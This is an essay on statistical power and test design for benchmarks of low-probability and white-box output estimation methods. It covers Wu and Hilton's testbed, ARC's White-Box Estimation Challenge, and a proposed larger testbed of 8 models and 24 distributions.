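The gaps and standard deviations come from the paired comparisons of the published losses. Eight distributions were enough only for ITGIS against QLD.

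The fourth column is unsuitable for planning because the observed gaps are uncertain. The four-layer gap of 0.44 has a standard error of 0.28. If the real gap is 0.2, detecting it takes about 120 distributions instead of 25. The formula can also give absurd answers when two methods nearly tie. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS beats QLD by 2.9 points of SPB loss, with a standard deviation of 87 because of *hex*, so the formula gives about 7,000 distributions.

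A builder should instead decide in advance how large a gap would matter. A gap of 0.25 is about a tenth of the constant's loss, and someone choosing a method could reasonably ignore anything smaller. A testbed with 32 distributions could then be useful for comparing ITGIS and MHIS even if it detected no difference. Its 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.18 on either side of the observed gap, so an observed gap of 0.10 in MHIS's favor would rule out an advantage of more than 0.28 for MHIS or more than 0.08 for ITGIS.

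### Why hand-picked distributions weaken the calculation

The formula assumes a random sample of distributions from a larger population. Wu and Hilton instead chose eight that seemed interesting and varied. That was sensible for a first testbed, but the resulting average doesn't describe any defined population. For example, nobody can say whether prompts with a repeated pattern, as in *icl*, should make up an eighth of the population or a thousandth. The weight matters because without *icl*, MHIS's average advantage over QLD falls from 0.42 to 0.29.

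Hand-picked distributions also tend to come in families, and related ones provide less information than unrelated ones. Suppose a builder has 24 distributions in eight families of three, and the differences between methods have a correlation of 0.5 within a family. The variance of the average is then 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2 times what it would be if all 24 were independent, so they provide only as much information as 12 independent distributions. Adding a version of *colon* that ends in a semicolon would increase the count without adding much evidence.

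The remedy is to write down a random procedure for generating distributions. For product distributions, it could randomly choose a source of text from a list of languages and programming languages, a rule for which tokens are allowed, a length between 10 and 40 tokens, and a number of fixed positions. The list would still reflect the builder's judgment, but the population of distributions would be explicit, and anyone could draw new ones from it. Some draws would have too few tokens in the probability band, as *hex* nearly did. The procedure should include a rule for handling these draws, because discarding them would leave out the kind of input on which GA-AMLS fails.

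### Why three models can't support a claim about scale

Testing more distributions can't establish Wu and Hilton's claim that MHIS does better relative to ITGIS on larger models, because the testbed has only one model of each size. From the one-layer model to the four-layer model, the balance between the two methods shifts towards MHIS by 0.63, with a standard deviation of 1.09 across distributions. About 24 distributions would be enough to show that these two models differ, but not that the number of layers is the reason.

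To isolate the effect of model size, a builder would have to train several models of each size from different starting points and check whether results differ more between sizes than within a size. Training such small models takes little computation by current standards.

The three models also come from one family, so even a clear trend from one layer to four would be weak evidence about a model with a hundred layers. Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether the errors they observed persist at modern scale.

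### A contest that draws its networks at random

The Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge, or WhestBench, avoids some of these problems. Contestants write an algorithm that takes the weights of a multilayer perceptron and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The task involves no rare outputs, and the networks are untrained. But the organizers draw each network's weights at random, so the test cases are a random sample from a defined population, and the organizers can generate as many more as they like.

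AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, scores each entry by its mean squared error on the final layer, multiplied by a factor that rewards using less computation. The reference values come from brute-force sampling, as in Wu and Hilton's testbed. According to AIcrowd's *ground truth* page, the official data sets use a billion samples per network, which leaves an error of about 2 × 10^-10. That is around 0.1% of a good published score from the first phase.

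AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) describes networks with 32 layers of 256 units each, and 1,000 public ones that contestants can use for development. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the organizers explain that they scored every Phase 1 entry on 50 public and 50 private networks. marius_binner, who started the thread, had noticed an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, and asked whether contestants could overfit to the public set.

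The organizers answered that these scores wouldn't decide the prizes. Each team could choose up to two entries for a final private rerun on newly generated networks. After seeing which entries were eligible, the organizers would use a statistical analysis to decide how many networks they needed to separate close competitors.

#### How noisy a score on 50 networks is

One contestant's results give an idea of how many networks that might take. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports an average score of 1.55 × 10^-7 on the 50 public networks. The worst network's score was 14 times the best network's, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 9.8 × 10^-8 to 1.94 × 10^-7. If the scores are roughly log-normal, their standard deviation is about 54% of their average, so the average over 50 networks has a standard error of about 8%.

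Another published entry scored 1.44 × 10^-7, which is about 7% lower. Both entries ran on the same networks, so the noise in the comparison depends on how correlated their scores are. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 90 networks if the correlation is 0.9, and about 450 if it is 0.5. Detecting a 1% difference would take about 4,600 networks, even with a correlation of 0.9.

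Participants found another problem with the 50 public networks. jamesrahenry's *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the contestants' write-ups, reports a check by another participant, keenanpepper. Only 0.19% of 20,000 random resamples from the full public set had an average error as low as that of the leaderboard networks. The difficult networks missing from the leaderboard accounted for about 36% of the full set's error. The leaderboard networks were therefore probably easier than a typical random draw, and doing well on difficult networks would have improved a method's leaderboard score little.

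Ranks can also change for reasons other than sampling noise. The census describes a contestant who fell from 16th to 40th place after AIcrowd changed how the software counts computation. The contestant's final entry was 3.1% better than the earlier one when the same version of the software scored both.

If a finish is very close, AIcrowd's rules provide for extra private networks to reduce the uncertainty. This is reasonable for a prize, since someone has to win. But a researcher who kept adding test cases until a difference became significant would get too many false positives. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

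#### What random drawing doesn't settle

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. ARC had expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, with 1,024 units in each of 16 layers, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

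How well cumulant propagation performs depends heavily on network depth. In measurements that the census attributes to a contestant, the advantage of ARC's third-order version fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32. A test on thousands of random 32-layer networks would have ranked the methods very precisely for that depth, but the ranking could have been wrong for four-layer networks. Drawing test cases at random removes the builder's influence over individual cases, but someone still has to choose the population they are drawn from.

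jamesrahenry's update of 18 August records that Phase 1 closed after a final rescore on the public leaderboard. The private rerun was still in progress when AIcrowd announced Phase 2, which accepted entries until 17 October 2026.

### A design for a larger testbed

Wu and Hilton's testbed would have 6,144 targets if every cell had 256. The designs below all use that number, so a given method's estimates would take about the same computation in each design. The designs differ in how they spread the targets over models and distributions. The last two columns give the smallest gap in Itakura–Saito loss between ITGIS and MHIS that each design would detect with 80% power, based on the rough variances above.

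| Models | Distributions | Targets per cell | Gap on the tested models | Gap on new models of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 32 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8 | 32 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 24 | 32 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

With 64 distributions and three models, a builder could learn a lot about those models but little about others. Eight models and 24 distributions give the best balance. Four of the models should be small and four large, each trained from a different starting point, so that the builder can separate the effect of size from chance differences between models. The builder could detect a shift of about 0.65 between sizes if models of the same size behave alike, but the shift would have to be larger if they don't.

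The builder should draw the 24 distributions using a written random procedure, after the methods are final. Wu and Hilton's eight distributions can be used to develop the methods.

Thirty-two targets are too few to compare two methods within a single cell, because only a gap of about 1.5 would be detectable, compared with about 0.5 for 256 targets. But each distribution would still have 256 targets across the eight models, which matters when a few failures dominate the score. If a method returns zero for 8% of the targets on a distribution, a sample of 32 would contain about 2.5 ± 1.5 such failures, while a sample of 256 would contain about 20 ± 4.

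The design would increase the number of reference runs from 103 billion to about 825 billion, because every cell needs its own 2^32 inputs. A builder could cut this to a quarter by using 2^30 inputs per cell and raising the band's lower edge to 4 × 10^-9, which keeps the same minimum number of expected hits. However, that would remove the rarest targets, where GA-AMLS has its largest advantage over QLD.

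Tuning could take even more compute. Wu and Hilton's temperature tuning took 900 estimates per cell for each importance sampling method, 3.5 times as many as the 256 targets required. Repeating this in 192 cells would take MHIS over 6,000 hours at its two-layer speed, compared with about 225 hours for the targets themselves. The builder should therefore set the temperatures by a fixed rule chosen on the development distributions, which would also keep the test distributions fully held out.
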